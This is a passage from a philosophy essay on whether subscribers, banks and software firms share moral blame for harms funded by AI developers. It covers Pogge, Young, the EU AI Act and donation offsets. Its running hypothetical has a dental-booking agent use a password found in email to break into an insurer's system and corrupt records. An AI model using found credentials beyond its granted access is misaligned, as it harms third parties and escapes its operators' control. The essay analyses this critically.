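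The dentist gave an ordinary instruction and had no reason to expect a break-in, so she has done little wrong. The software company gave the agent a whole mailbox and an unrestricted web browser when it needed only the insurer's claims form, and didn't make it ask a person before logging in anywhere new. The developer trained a model that treats finding a password as permission to use it. The insurer was careless too, because it left an emailed password working for months.

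As with Pogge's two factories, the developer and the software company could each be responsible for most of the harm, because either could have prevented it. But the shares of the repair bill must add up to $90,000. The split below is a rough moral judgement that leaves out the insurer's carelessness, and a court might divide the bill differently.

| What happened beforehand | Developer | Software company | Dentist |
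|---|---|---|---|
| The developer warned that the model uses passwords it finds, and the company ignored the warning | $10,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| The developer knew this and told nobody | $55,000 | $35,000 | $0 |
| The company blocked outside logins, but the dentist read a warning and switched the block off | $10,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The developer pays something even if it gave a warning, because it sold a model that breaks into other people's systems. An agent that files claims doesn't need full access to the mailbox, so the company pays something even if nobody warned it. The company also pays a little when the dentist is mostly to blame, because it made an important safeguard easy to switch off.

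A bank that builds its own agents is in the same position as the software company. If its staff only use a chatbot to draft reports, the bank has fewer ways to harm outsiders directly, and the main question is again whether it should pay the developer.

### One university among many

Like a subscriber, an organisation can argue that its custom makes no difference. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht (2025) examines this argument for universities, asking whether a single university has strong moral reasons to ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI. More than 27% of top American research universities already discouraged such use. He considers complaints about labour, the environment and privacy. For example, companies have paid workers in countries such as Kenya as little as $1.50 an hour to sort through disturbing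 material, and students may reveal personal information that developers then exploit.

Some critics think a university makes such harms worse by allowing AI. De Fine Licht replies that developers build general-purpose models for everyone, so one university's ban would not stop a training run. By his figures, training GPT-4 took as much energy as 2,000 American households use in a year, and the country has about 145 million homes. He considers Parfit's example of the torturers and Broome's argument about expected harm, but still thinks one university's effect on the climate is practically zero. Water use might depend more on how much students use AI, though a ban could lead them to use it secretly, with less protection for their privacy. A lenient university might also influence others, but he expects this only of places like Harvard and MIT.

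Other critics say that a university should not take part in wrongdoing even if its participation makes no difference. De Fine Licht answers that low pay is not essential to AI, and that developers could afford to treat their workers well. Universities can also use tools built on freely available models, which puts them further from the original wrong. Since their job is education, they may do better to teach responsible use and press for fair labour than to refuse AI altogether. A ban could leave their students at a disadvantage, so a university might face a dilemma even if the critics are right.

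De Fine Licht adds that the critics' reasoning would also forbid computers. Their materials often come from mines that pollute and exploit people, so a university that refused to take part in any such wrong could hardly function. He considers this absurd and concludes that the critics' reasoning is flawed.

His paper does not discuss catastrophic risk, and some of its replies work less well there. He can fairly say that the electricity for training today's model has already been used, but the danger of catastrophe comes mainly from later models, which customers' payments help to fund. "Practically zero" is not obviously right either. The illustrative figures that gave 380 expected deaths a year for the bank's contract would give 160 for a university that pays $1 million. Those figures could easily be far too high, but a university would need the same arguments as a subscriber to show that.

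A developer could raise its workers' pay next month, but if Hubinger is right about Anthropic, nobody yet has a plan for superintelligence. So the fact that the wrong is avoidable in principle is a reason to buy from a developer that has avoided it, but little reason to buy from one that hasn't. The point about free models is stronger, because a university that runs one on its own computers pays no frontier developer.

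The objection about computers defeats a rule against taking part in any wrong, however hard it is to avoid. It is weaker against a rule that weighs the wrong against the difficulty of avoiding it, because universities managed without chatbots until a few years ago and could not now manage without computers. But a version of the objection does apply to AI, because many universities buy email and office software from Microsoft, which is an investor in OpenAI. If paying OpenAI is wrong, paying Microsoft might be too. A university could reply that much less of each dollar it pays Microsoft goes towards training frontier models. That seems right, but the university then has to accept that complicity is a matter of degree.

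De Fine Licht is also arguing against bans on students' *use*. A university can let students use chatbots without buying any itself, so he could be right about bans even if the university ought to cancel its contract.

He expects more of universities acting together. Developers want them as customers, recruit their graduates and care about their reputation among students, and many developers have published ethical policies that universities could hold them to. He thinks this may give universities stricter responsibilities than other organisations.

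This argument applies to catastrophic risk at least as well as to wages, though universities spend too little to have much effect as customers. A hundred universities paying $1 million each would supply 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue, and refusing to host its recruiters might worry the company more. Businesses spend far more. Enterprise customers paid Anthropic about $13.1 billion in half a year, so a group that accounted for a tenth of that could withhold $1.3 billion. Boycotts by individuals have had little effect on developers' revenue, but a few hundred purchasing departments should be easier to organise than millions of subscribers.

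### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are a widely accepted standard for harm that involves a company's business partners. They apply to every business but are not binding law. They distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it because a business partner's harmful conduct is connected with the company's own operations, products or services.

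*A Human Rights Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a guide from the sustainable-business organisation BSR, uses examples from generative AI to distinguish causing harm from contributing to it. A security company that designs an AI surveillance tool and uses it on dissidents *causes* harm, so it must stop and provide a remedy. A company *contributes* if it has "facilitated, enabled, incentivized, or motivated" someone else to do harm, as when a supplier knowingly gives a developer discriminatory training data. It should end its contribution, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm, and help remedy the harm done.

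A company that is only *directly linked* to a harm does not have to provide a remedy. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, it should try to influence whoever is causing the harm. Under the Guiding Principles, a company with too little influence should seek more, perhaps by working with other companies, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

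The dental software company causes harm when its agent corrupts the insurer's records. The bank's case is less clear. "Enabled" and "incentivized" seem to cover paying a reckless developer, and would clearly cover a contract that required much more powerful models by a fixed date. But the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which use the same three relations, exclude minor or trivial contributions, and the bank supplies only about one dollar in 21,000 of OpenAI's revenue.

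The bank may not even be directly linked to the danger. If a factory forces its workers to do overtime to finish a brand's shirts, the brand is linked to the overtime, but it is less clearly linked to what the factory does for another customer. Similarly, the bank uses today's model, while most of the danger comes from training the next one.

The bank should probably do much the same whichever relation applies. It should find out what the developer is doing, press it to be more careful, and join with other customers if it can't achieve much alone. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, and severity depends partly on whether anyone could repair the damage. A bank that questions a developer about data protection and never mentions catastrophe therefore has its priorities wrong. None of this applies to the woman with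 the chatbot, because she is not a business.

Some countries, including Germany, legally require large companies to check their supply chains for human rights abuses. But Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, finds that only some of these laws apply to AI companies, partly because many of the laws cover physical goods rather than services. Johnston focuses mainly on harms such as dangerous mining and the treatment of low-paid data workers. A law that required a bank to check its suppliers for those harms would not necessarily require it to consider the risk of an AI takeover.

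### What European law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company's duties depend on what it does with AI, not on how much it pays a developer. A *provider* develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. The Act exempts people who use AI only for personal purposes from deployers' duties, so a woman who asks AI about her taxes has none of them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes this exemption.

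The strictest rules for deployers apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for certain listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules through amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

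| Role | Example | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | OpenAI or Anthropic | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to integrators | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of an AI system that talks to people | The dental software company | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The same company, if its agent sorts emergency patients | Show that the system meets the Act's safety requirements | 2 December 2027 for listed purposes, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
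| Deployer of a high-risk system | The bank, if it uses AI to score loan applicants | Follow the instructions, supervise the system and report serious incidents | The same two dates |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of the most powerful models must also test their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models already on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

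The European Commission's *Article 26* lists what the bank would have to do if it scored loan applicants with AI. It must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. For a chatbot that drafts reports, the bank mostly has to help its staff learn about AI. Before the Omnibus weakened this duty, the bank had to ensure, as far as possible, that staff had "a sufficient level" of knowledge.

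A customer can also become a provider under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A dental practice that set its booking agent to decide which callers needed emergency treatment might take on a provider's duties. The original provider would then have to disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

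The rule for modifying the underlying model is more lenient. In the Commission's view, a company becomes a provider of the model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original training, and it then has to document only those changes. Few integrators would come near that threshold. In June 2026 the Commission was still writing guidelines on how to divide duties between the companies involved, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

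### Legal duties and moral ones

The law places more duties on the bank and the software company than on the woman, which fits the moral differences between them. But lawmakers also have practical reasons for exempting individuals. Schnurr argues in *Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act* that responsibility should follow "the actors best placed to manage risk", and inspecting every household with a chatbot would be impractical. The woman's exemption is therefore weak evidence that she does nothing wrong by paying.

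One passage of the Omnibus addresses a case close to hers. The EU has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, including systems whose providers fail to install reasonable safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban does not stop customers from using an inadequately protected system for lawful purposes. Someone who uses it to retouch holiday photos is not breaking the ban, though the provider is. The law determines what the authorities may punish, but she might still have a moral reason to switch providers.

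Moral duties also don't depend on when the law takes effect. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A bank that uses AI to reject loan applicants today already owes them competent supervision of the system, and the postponement would be a poor excuse for not providing it.

Legal duties can still affect moral ones. Once a developer has to tell the software company about its model's limits, the company can no longer plead ignorance of them. The rules are also some evidence that lawmakers think the precautions are not too burdensome. If moral responsibility for machines depends partly on shared conventions, as Woollard suggests, laws like this one also shape that responsibility by helping to create those conventions.

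The Act offers much less guidance about payment. None of its duties for customers concerns what a developer does with their money, and it exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on sale. A bank could comply with the whole Act and still help fund training that puts everyone at risk, if the supposition about developers is right.

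## Can a buyer keep paying and make up for it?

A bank that worries about what its payments fund but wants to keep its chatbots might try to make up for it, for example with a large gift to safety research. Pogge offers citizens a similar option. In a passage that Steinhoff quotes, he accepts that people could fulfil their negative duty by becoming hermits or emigrating, but thinks they could do so "more plausibly" by working for reform or by "shielding the victims of injustice from the harms I help produce". Pogge calls this compensating. According to Anwander's *Contributing and Benefiting* (2005), Pogge holds that what people owe depends on how much they contribute to unjust institutions and how much they benefit from them.

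If the same rule applied to AI, the bank would owe far more than the woman with the chatbot, because it pays 10,000 times as much. A freelancer who doubles her income with a $20 subscription would owe more than someone who pays the same amount for entertainment.

### Bodyguards for the victim

Steinhoff denies that people can keep a duty not to harm in this way. A man who joins a plot to kill someone and also hires bodyguards for the victim has still broken his duty if the plot succeeds. Paying damages afterwards doesn't keep the duty either because, as Steinhoff notes, following the philosopher Tim Hayward, there is nothing to compensate until the harm has happened.

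Preventing the harm is different. Steinhoff imagines a mining executive who hires a security firm notorious for rape and murder, then hires a second firm to protect the people living nearby. Steinhoff agrees that if the second firm stops every attack, the executive has kept his duty not to let the first firm harm those people. But, as in the case of the child abuser in the kindergarten, he has still wrongly put people at risk.

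Steinhoff thinks that affluent citizens cannot do even as well as the executive. Someone who gives all her money to Oxfam may save some people, but thousands of others still die of poverty the next day, and saving one person does not undo harm to another. He also asks what the unit of measurement could be, and how prestigious a journal must be for an article against poverty to make up for five weeks of contributing to it. Pogge's answer is to estimate what ending severe poverty would cost and divide the bill among affluent people according to their incomes. He advises them to err on the side of paying too much. The resulting figure is a fair share of the cost of the remedy and does not measure the damage any one person has done.

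Steinhoff's claim that people can owe compensation only for breaking a duty seems too strong. The hiker who broke into a hut to survive a blizzard did nothing wrong but still owed the owner for the damage. So it is sometimes permissible to harm somebody and compensate them afterwards. But this may not excuse the woman with the chatbot, because she would only have to fill in her own tax forms without it, while the hiker would have died without shelter.

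### Leaving is easier for buyers

Steinhoff's argument about bodyguards is part of his objection to Pogge. If citizens cannot fulfil the duty not to harm through aid and reform, they would have to become hermits after all, and Steinhoff thinks an accusation with such an unreasonable result must be mistaken.

A subscriber cannot escape Steinhoff's objection in the same way, because canceling is a nuisance but not an absurd thing to ask of her. The objection therefore rules out continuing to pay and making up for it.

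As long as its dentists depend on the agent, the software company is closer to the position of Pogge's citizens. For now, its best option may be Pogge's, which is to stay, limit the damage and press for reform. But it could rebuild its product around another model within a year or two, which is much easier than emigrating with a family.

AI buyers also have an advantage over Pogge's citizens, whose gifts to Oxfam usually save people other than those the world economy harms. An AI takeover would threaten everybody, so if a buyer's gift lowered the chance of a takeover by as much as her payments raised it, nobody would be in more danger than if she had neither paid nor given. The mining executive's neighbours, by contrast, are still in more danger than before he hired anyone, because the second firm might fail.

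Offsetting the harm may still not be enough. A driver who races past a school cannot excuse himself by paying for a crossing guard, even if the guard keeps the children as safe as before. He could have paid for the guard and slowed down too. Similarly, the woman could give to safety research and also cancel her subscription. An offset is easier to defend when cancelling would mean giving up something important, as it would for the translator who needs a chatbot to earn her rent.

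### Does benefiting create a debt?

Pogge also writes of a negative duty not to profit from injustice. Anwander assumes there is a negative duty not to *contribute* to injustice, but denies that there is one not to *benefit* from it. Goodin and Pasternak point out in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing* that philosophers also disagree about whether people who merely benefit from a wrong ought to give up their gains.

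Some benefits don't seem to create any debt. Barry and Wiens's *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* gives the example of Bill, who runs into a café to escape a terrorist's bomb and meets Susan there. They start a business and get rich. They would never have met without the bomb, but they don't seem to owe its victims more than other rich people do.

Butt's *On Benefiting from Injustice* gives a case that points the other way. A man comes home to find his driveway newly paved. His neighbour had paid £500 for the work, but an enemy of the neighbour tricked the builders into paving the wrong drive and then vanished. The man would never have paid £500, but he would happily have paid £200. Butt thinks he should give his neighbour £200, because that would leave him no worse off than if the trick had never happened. Butt also thinks it is inconsistent to condemn an injustice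 while refusing to give up what one gained from it.

Barry and Wiens think beneficiaries owe something only if keeping the benefit sustains the wrong. If Susan had innocently accepted a stolen car, the owner's claim to it would go unmet for as long as she kept it. But her profits from the business take nothing from the bomb's victims. People can also sustain a wrong by keeping benefits that an institution gave them in violation of other people's claims. Barry and Wiens think this applies to shoppers who buy cheap clothes from sweatshops, who owe the workers compensation or some effort towards reform even if they had no way of knowing about the conditions.

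AI buyers may be in the same position as those shoppers if developers' haste brings them better chatbots sooner. Suppose careful development would have delayed the woman's chatbot by two years, and it is worth $15 a month more to her than the older one she would otherwise be using. Her gain from the haste is $180 a year, not the chatbot's whole value, and on Butt's view she would owe up to $180 a year.

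It is less clear whom she would owe, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims. Butt's argument concerns people who have lost something. Barry and Wiens also count cases in which someone violates a person's right without making that person worse off. If people have a right not to be recklessly endangered, the woman could owe them something before anyone gets hurt. Her debt would end if the developer reformed. Barry and Wiens similarly hold that men who gained from a law firm's discrimination owe their female colleagues nothing more once the firm has fully compensated the women and changed its practices.

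Butt's limit could excuse the woman, because the developers' haste endangers her too. Suppose it adds one in a thousand to her chance of dying this year. Most people would pay much more than $180 to avoid that, so she is worse off overall than if the developers had been careful. On Butt's test, she is therefore one of the victims of their wrong and owes nothing. The owners of the software company might still owe something, because they could gain millions.

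People who never pay can gain as much as buyers. A free user may get the same help with her letters, and a patient whose life is saved by a drug that AI helped design gains far more. If benefiting were enough to create a debt, the patient could owe more than any subscriber. Robert Fullinwider, who invented the driveway example, thinks people who benefit involuntarily owe nothing, which could excuse the patient. But he thinks those who benefit knowingly and by choice may be less than innocent and should perhaps bear some of the cost. Avia Pasternak goes further and thinks voluntary beneficiaries may owe more than they gained.

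Both philosophers can distinguish the patient, who had little choice, from the woman with the chatbot. But the free user also chose to benefit and may have read the same warnings. If the woman owes more than the free user, it must be because of the effect of her payments.

### Matching the subscription

Some people who worry about AI have tried to offset the effects of paying for it. In *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?*, a user of the internet forum LessWrong proposed matching each monthly $20 payment with $20 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. The user would think of the chatbot as costing $40 a month, with half going to safety research.

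*Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (Ladish, 2023) announced a similar plan. Ladish expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years, and decided to give $240 to MIRI and $240 to GovAI, a centre that studies how to govern AI. He thought OpenAI was reckless, but he also thought the world would be worse off if people who worried about AI, especially those working on safety or policy, went without such useful tools. That is a good reason for a safety researcher to subscribe, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants a chatbot to help with her tax forms.

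When asked why he matched the payment exactly, Ladish said he had no principled reason except that it was an obvious figure for people to settle on. In a discussion on *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, a commenter thought $10 a year would more than offset a $20-a-month subscription, but admitted they hadn't thought much about the ratio.

*How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* gives a more careful estimate, which works roughly like this:

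Gift needed = payment × extra developer spending per dollar paid × (yearly cost of offsetting all the developers' harm ÷ developers' total yearly spending)

The post assumes that an extra dollar of revenue typically adds about $7 to a company's value, and that companies raise 5% to 20% of their value from investors. At 10%, each dollar from a customer leads to 70 cents of extra spending. The post estimates the developers' total spending in 2026 at $66 billion. It estimates that offsetting all their harm would cost 10 to 100 times what the safety community was spending, or about $300 million to $10 billion a year.

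If the cost were $5 billion, the woman's $240 would lead to $168 of extra spending, and she would need to give about $13. The post's median estimate is similar, at 6 cents per subscription dollar. But its average is 87 cents, or $209 a year for her, because of a small chance that she would need to give much more. The post's author, who subscribes to Claude, rounded this up and decided to give a dollar for every dollar spent.

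The author admits to having "no clue" what offsetting all the harm would cost, which makes that figure the weakest input in the calculation. The author also assumes that enough money would make AI safe, while calling that assumption clearly false. If developers have no plan for controlling superintelligence, as Hubinger said of Anthropic, extra money may not produce one in time. Safety research can even speed up AI development. Christiano's method of training models on people's ratings came out of safety work and helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

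Where a buyer should send the money depends on what she wants it to achieve. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, contrasts two views about gains from a wrong. One is that people should use the gains to put right that particular wrong, and the other is that the gains may go into a general pool. A buyer who only wants to be rid of tainted gains could give them to a malaria charity, but one who wants to cancel out the danger she adds has to spend the money on reducing that danger.

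Ladish mentions the objection, from people who judge acts by their results, that if the woman has $240 to give away, she should give it wherever it does the most good, even if that has nothing to do with AI. Ladish partly agrees, but replies that a public offset shows other people she takes the problem seriously, which may help them act together. This works only if she tells people about it, so the argument is stronger for the bank, whose gift might make the news.

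If the woman pays $240 for the chatbot and gives $209 to offset it, she spends $449 and, at best, leaves the danger as it was. She would save $240 and make everyone slightly safer if she cancelled and gave the $209 anyway. She should therefore offset only if the chatbot is worth a lot to her. A commenter on *Cancelling GPT subscription* sensibly suggested that if the chatbot isn't worth the price of the subscription plus the offset, it may not be worth the harm.

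### Could anyone compensate for extinction?

An offset is an attempt to prevent harm, while compensation comes afterwards. Compensation works well enough for many of the harms AI might do. For example, when the dental agent corrupted the insurer's records, $90,000 paid for the repairs, and the software company could have bought insurance against such accidents.

Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Theories of what beneficiaries owe are little help here, since Barry and Wiens set aside cases in which the victim has died.

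If the woman divided $240 among 8 billion people to compensate them in advance for the danger, each would get three millionths of a cent. Even if OpenAI's customters together gave away as much as its whole yearly revenue of $50 billion, each person would get only $6.25. On the illustrative figures used earlier, those customers together add about one in a thousand to the chance that everyone dies. Few people would accept $6.25 for that, and nobody has asked them whether they would. A gift can therefore make up for adding to the risk of extinction only if it makes extinction less likely.

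### Four ways to respond

Buyers who are unhappy about paying a developer can cancel, switch to another developer, offset their payments, or stay and press for reform. The offsets in this table use the estimates of 6 and 87 cents per dollar.

| | Woman with the chatbot | Bank | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Writes her own letters and saves $240 a year | Saves $2.4 million a year, but staff lose a tool they may rely on | Cannot do it this month without abandoning the dentists |
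| Switch | Takes a few minutes | Can make safety a condition when it next chooses a supplier, or run a freely available model itself | Has to rebuild and retest its product |
| Offset | $14 to $209 a year | $144,000 to $2.1 million a year | $72,000 to $1 million a year |
| Stay and press for reform | Can write a letter, which the developer will probably ignore | Can ask questions and negotiate terms | Has little influence alone, more with other integrators |

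The best response depends partly on why paying is wrong. If a buyer is doing harm, like the woman who hired a baker to set off explosives beside a playground, she should stop. Making a matching gift would be like hiring bodyguards for someone she was paying to have killed. Among AI buyers, customers who demand more powerful models as fast as possible come closest to this case.

Most purchases are better described as enabling harm, which is easier to excuse. The woman should still cancel, because she would lose so little. The software company may keep paying while it arranges to leave, and it is reasonable to ask it for an offset in the meantime.

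If the problem is complicity, an offset is less useful. A customer who gives $20 to MIRI still funds OpenAI. Switching developers helps only if the new one isn't doing the same wrong. Pressing for reform shows that a buyer doesn't share the developer's aims, which makes her less blameworthy on Lepora and Goodin's theory.

Offsetting fits best with the view that only expected harm matters. On that view, paying the developer and also making a donation that removes as much danger as the payment adds is as good as not paying. If the wrong lies in benefiting from the developer's haste, the buyer can keep her subscription but should give up what she gained from that haste. If she is only failing to prevent harm, she has no special obligation to make up for it and can support a different cause.

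Cancelling is the safest choice for the woman, because it avoids adding to the harm on any of these views and she would lose little. The bank has a better case for staying, because a developer might listen to it. But Steinhoff is right that trying to reform something is not the same as preventing the harm it does, and a bank could ask polite questions for years while paying $2.4 million a year. Its case would be more convincing if it told the developer what had to change, such as letting independent inspectors examine how it trains its models, and set a date for leaving if that didn't happen.

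## Do buyers have duties even if they do no harm?

Even if the woman with the chatbot is right that her $20 a month harms nobody, she may still have to do something about the danger from AI, because people have positive duties to help others as well as negative duties not to harm them. Pogge built his argument on negative duties to convince readers who thought they owed strangers nothing more. Some philosophers think this gives negative duties too much importance, and that buyers could owe a lot to the people AI endangers without having harmed them.

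### When ordinary life does harm

Negative duties appeal to people largely because they seem easier to keep than positive ones, since most people get through the day without killing or robbing anyone. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, argues that this difference has shrunk because of what she calls the New Harms. Driving to work adds to climate change, a cheap shirt may come from a sweatshop, and the metal in a phone may have helped to pay for a war. To avoid all such harms, people would have to investigate almost everything they buy, which could be as demanding as any duty to give to charity.

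Lichtenberg concludes that if the sacrifice required of a person can limit positive duties, it can limit negative ones too. She does not conclude that negative duties are weaker than people thought. Murder seems to be a counterexample, because a man must not kill his uncle even to avoid losing $10,000, whereas having to give up $10,000 would reduce his responsibility to help the homeless. But Lichtenberg thinks murder may be a misleading example. American courts have judged carelessness by a rule from Judge Learned Hand, which makes people liable for an accident only if precautions would have cost less than the probability of the damage multiplied by its size. She suggests this might be a useful model for the New Harms.

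Suppose the chatbot is worth $500 a year to the woman and costs her $240, so she would lose $260 a year by cancelling. If a life is worth $10 million, the illustrative figure of 0.04 expected deaths a year amounts to $400,000 of expected harm. If all three uncertain inputs are ten times lower, the expected harm is $400, which is still more than $260. On Hand's rule she should cancel in both cases, but not if her money has no effect or makes AI safer.

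The woman can also cancel her subscription without investigating everything else she buys, so if she has a negative duty not to pay, it is nearly as easy to meet as traditional negative duties. The bank would find it harder, because its email, payroll and security software may all contain AI models.

Lichtenberg accepts one important difference between harming and failing to help. If a child is drowning, the person who knocked her into the water, even by accident, has an extra reason to save her. But a passer-by already has a very strong reason, and the extra reason may not add much. If the developers' warnings are roughly right, everyone has a strong reason to help prevent a catastrophe, so whether a customer's $20 a month contributes to one may matter less than it seemed.

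A positive duty might not require the woman to cancel, though. Lichtenberg tentatively suggests that people are more likely to make a difference by giving money to a good cause than by putting the same effort into avoiding harm. Refusing to buy something can still set an example. In the 1790s, more than 300,000 of England's 8 million people joined a sugar boycott to oppose the slave trade. A subscriber who cancels without telling anyone sets no example, and she might do more good by supporting a campaign for better laws.

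### Responsibility without blame

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory of what ordinary people owe when a whole system causes harm. Her *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) uses the example of sweatshops. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner who hires thugs to beat his workers is plainly to blame. But an owner who pays low wages may say that rivals would undercut him if he raised them, and a poor country's government may fear losing factories if it tightens its rules. Young calls the result *structural injustice*, in which large groups of people suffer domination or deprivation because many others pursue their own goals under rules that most people accept.

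We usually hold people responsible for a harm if they caused it voluntarily and knew what they were doing. Young calls this the liability model, and she keeps it for people like the owner who hires thugs. She adds a *social connection model* for everyone else whose actions contribute to the injustice, including the workers, who know the conditions best and have the most to gain from changing them. Under this model, people are responsible for changing the system rather than punished for the past, and Young does not blame shoppers for buying the clothes. The responsibility is shared because nobody can separate one shopper's part in the outcome from another's. People can fulfil it only by acting together, since a single shopper who boycotted every suspect factory would not change conditions in any of them.

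An AI developer that recklessly endangers people is itself to blame. Young's theory does not excuse it, even though developers can sound like her factory owners when they blame competition for their haste. Sharma (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, similarly holds large technology companies morally responsible for harmful mining and labour in AI's supply chains, because they have the power to change these practices. Ordinary people have a political responsibility to help bring about change.

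Young thought that some people owe more than others. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, discuss four considerations she proposed for deciding how much responsibility to take on: a person's power over the system, the privilege it gives them, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others. The table applies these considerations to the three buyers and to a neighbour who has never used a chatbot.

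| | Woman with the chatbot | Bank | Software company | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Can cancel and say why | Can question the developer and move a $2.4 million contract | Controls what its agent can reach, but has little influence over the developer | Can vote and campaign |
| Privilege | Help with letters and forms | Faster work by 10,000 staff | Its whole product | None from the chatbot |
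| Interest in change | In danger like everyone else, but likes better chatbots | Its staff are in danger, but it wants better tools | Its staff are in danger, but it profits from better models | In danger, with no chatbot to lose |
| Collective ability | Can join a campaign | Can work with other banks and their regulators | Can work with other integrators | Can join a campaign |

The bank has the most power and probably the most collective ability, while the neighbour has the clearest interest in change. Beck (2020) notes in *Two forms of responsibility* that the people with the most power over an unjust system often have the least interest in changing it.

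Privilege is harder to interpret. Barry and Macdonald note that poorer shoppers may benefit most from sweatshops, because they could not otherwise afford so many clothes, while richer shoppers could more easily pay extra. Similarly, a translator who needs a chatbot to earn her rent may benefit from it more than anyone at the bank, but the bank could more easily give it up. Since Young's aim is to change the system, it seems more sensible to ask the most of people who can bear the burden.

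### Debate and the decision to pay

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies Young's model to AI rather than clothes, and combines it with the work of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel thought that everyone shares a responsibility to notice problems, discuss them and make sure that someone takes on the job of solving them. For example, if 20 people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble and each assumes that someone else has phoned for help, they have together failed to give anyone the job of phoning, even though no individual failed at a job they had been given.

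Buddeberg wants citizens to expose the injustices behind AI and to examine the rules that govern it. She describes the long hours and poor pay of data labellers in East Africa and South-East Asia, and the power of the few companies that control the industry. She also worries about weapons and artificial viruses, and favours laws that would slow AI down "so that we do not lose control over it". She thinks people share this responsibility as users and as citizens, even if they are unlikely to succeed.

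Buddeberg does not say whether they should stop paying for AI. She thinks its injustices are harder to fight than those behind cheap clothes, partly because AI is now "virtually impossible to avoid". The woman can avoid her subscription, though she may not be able to avoid the AI that sorts job applications or reads hospital scans. She could join every debate that Buddeberg recommends and still have to decide whether to pay next month. But if she cancels and never thinks about AI again, she has not done what Buddeberg asks.

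### Can a government enforce a duty to help?

Buddeberg and Young both hope people will persuade each other to act, but a government can also make them contribute. In *Basic Positive Duties of Justice and Narveson’s Libertarian Challenge*, Gilabert argues that some positive duties are duties of justice and not only of charity, so a government may enforce them. He is answering libertarians, who think a government may force people to leave each other alone but not to help each other. Gilabert agrees with Pogge that people who cause poverty owe the poor assistance as a matter of justice, but he thinks people who did not cause it can owe this too.

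Many laws already enforce positive duties, such as the French and German laws on rescue and the taxes that pay for ambulances and flood defences. Flood defences are a closer comparison for AI than the severe poverty Gilabert writes about, because they protect people from a shared danger that few could escape alone.

A libertarian could reply that AI safety needs no positive duties, because a government can forbid developers to endanger people. That is a good reply about the ban itself, but someone has to pay for the inspectors who enforce it. Suppose inspections and safety research cost the United States $5 billion a year. If 150 million taxpayers shared the bill equally, each would pay about $33, even those who had never used a chatbot. The government could instead charge customers in proportion to what they spend on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $118 billion a year, so if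 their customers paid the whole bill, the woman would owe about $10 and the bank about $102,000. A general tax fits a duty that everyone has, but charging only customers would be fair only if they had some reason to pay more than their neighbours.

### Do buyers owe anything extra?

If buyers do no harm, a duty to prevent harm does not apply to them in particular. A rich neighbour who has never used a chatbot could do more about AI than the woman, and might therefore owe more. Young could say that only the woman is connected to the danger, but the neighbour may be connected too, through a pension that owns shares in Microsoft. Beck adds that people can have humanitarian reasons to change an unjust system even if they have no connection to it. Lichtenberg's extra reason would apply to buyers in particular, but only if they have contributed to the danger.

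Another reason to ask more of buyers is that some of them can help prevent harm, whether or not they are at fault. If a child is drowning and only one bystander has a rope, that person should throw it, even if everyone there is equally innocent. An enterprise customer is in a similar position, because it can ask a developer how it contains its models and refuse to renew the contract if the answer is poor. The neighbour cannot do this, and the woman can do so only with very little influence.

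Buyers may therefore have to do different things from other people without owing more overall. Some companies that have never bought access can also influence developers, who want their business. A bank considering its first contract could ask the same questions as one renewing its contract, and might get better answers.

### Does a duty without blame have any force?

Suppose the bank could easily join other customers in demanding inspections but does nothing for ten years. Barry and Macdonald object that on Young's model, the bank would have no stronger duty to act in 2036 than in 2026, because past failures don't count against anyone. If the bank knows that nobody will hold its inaction against it, it has less reason to act now.

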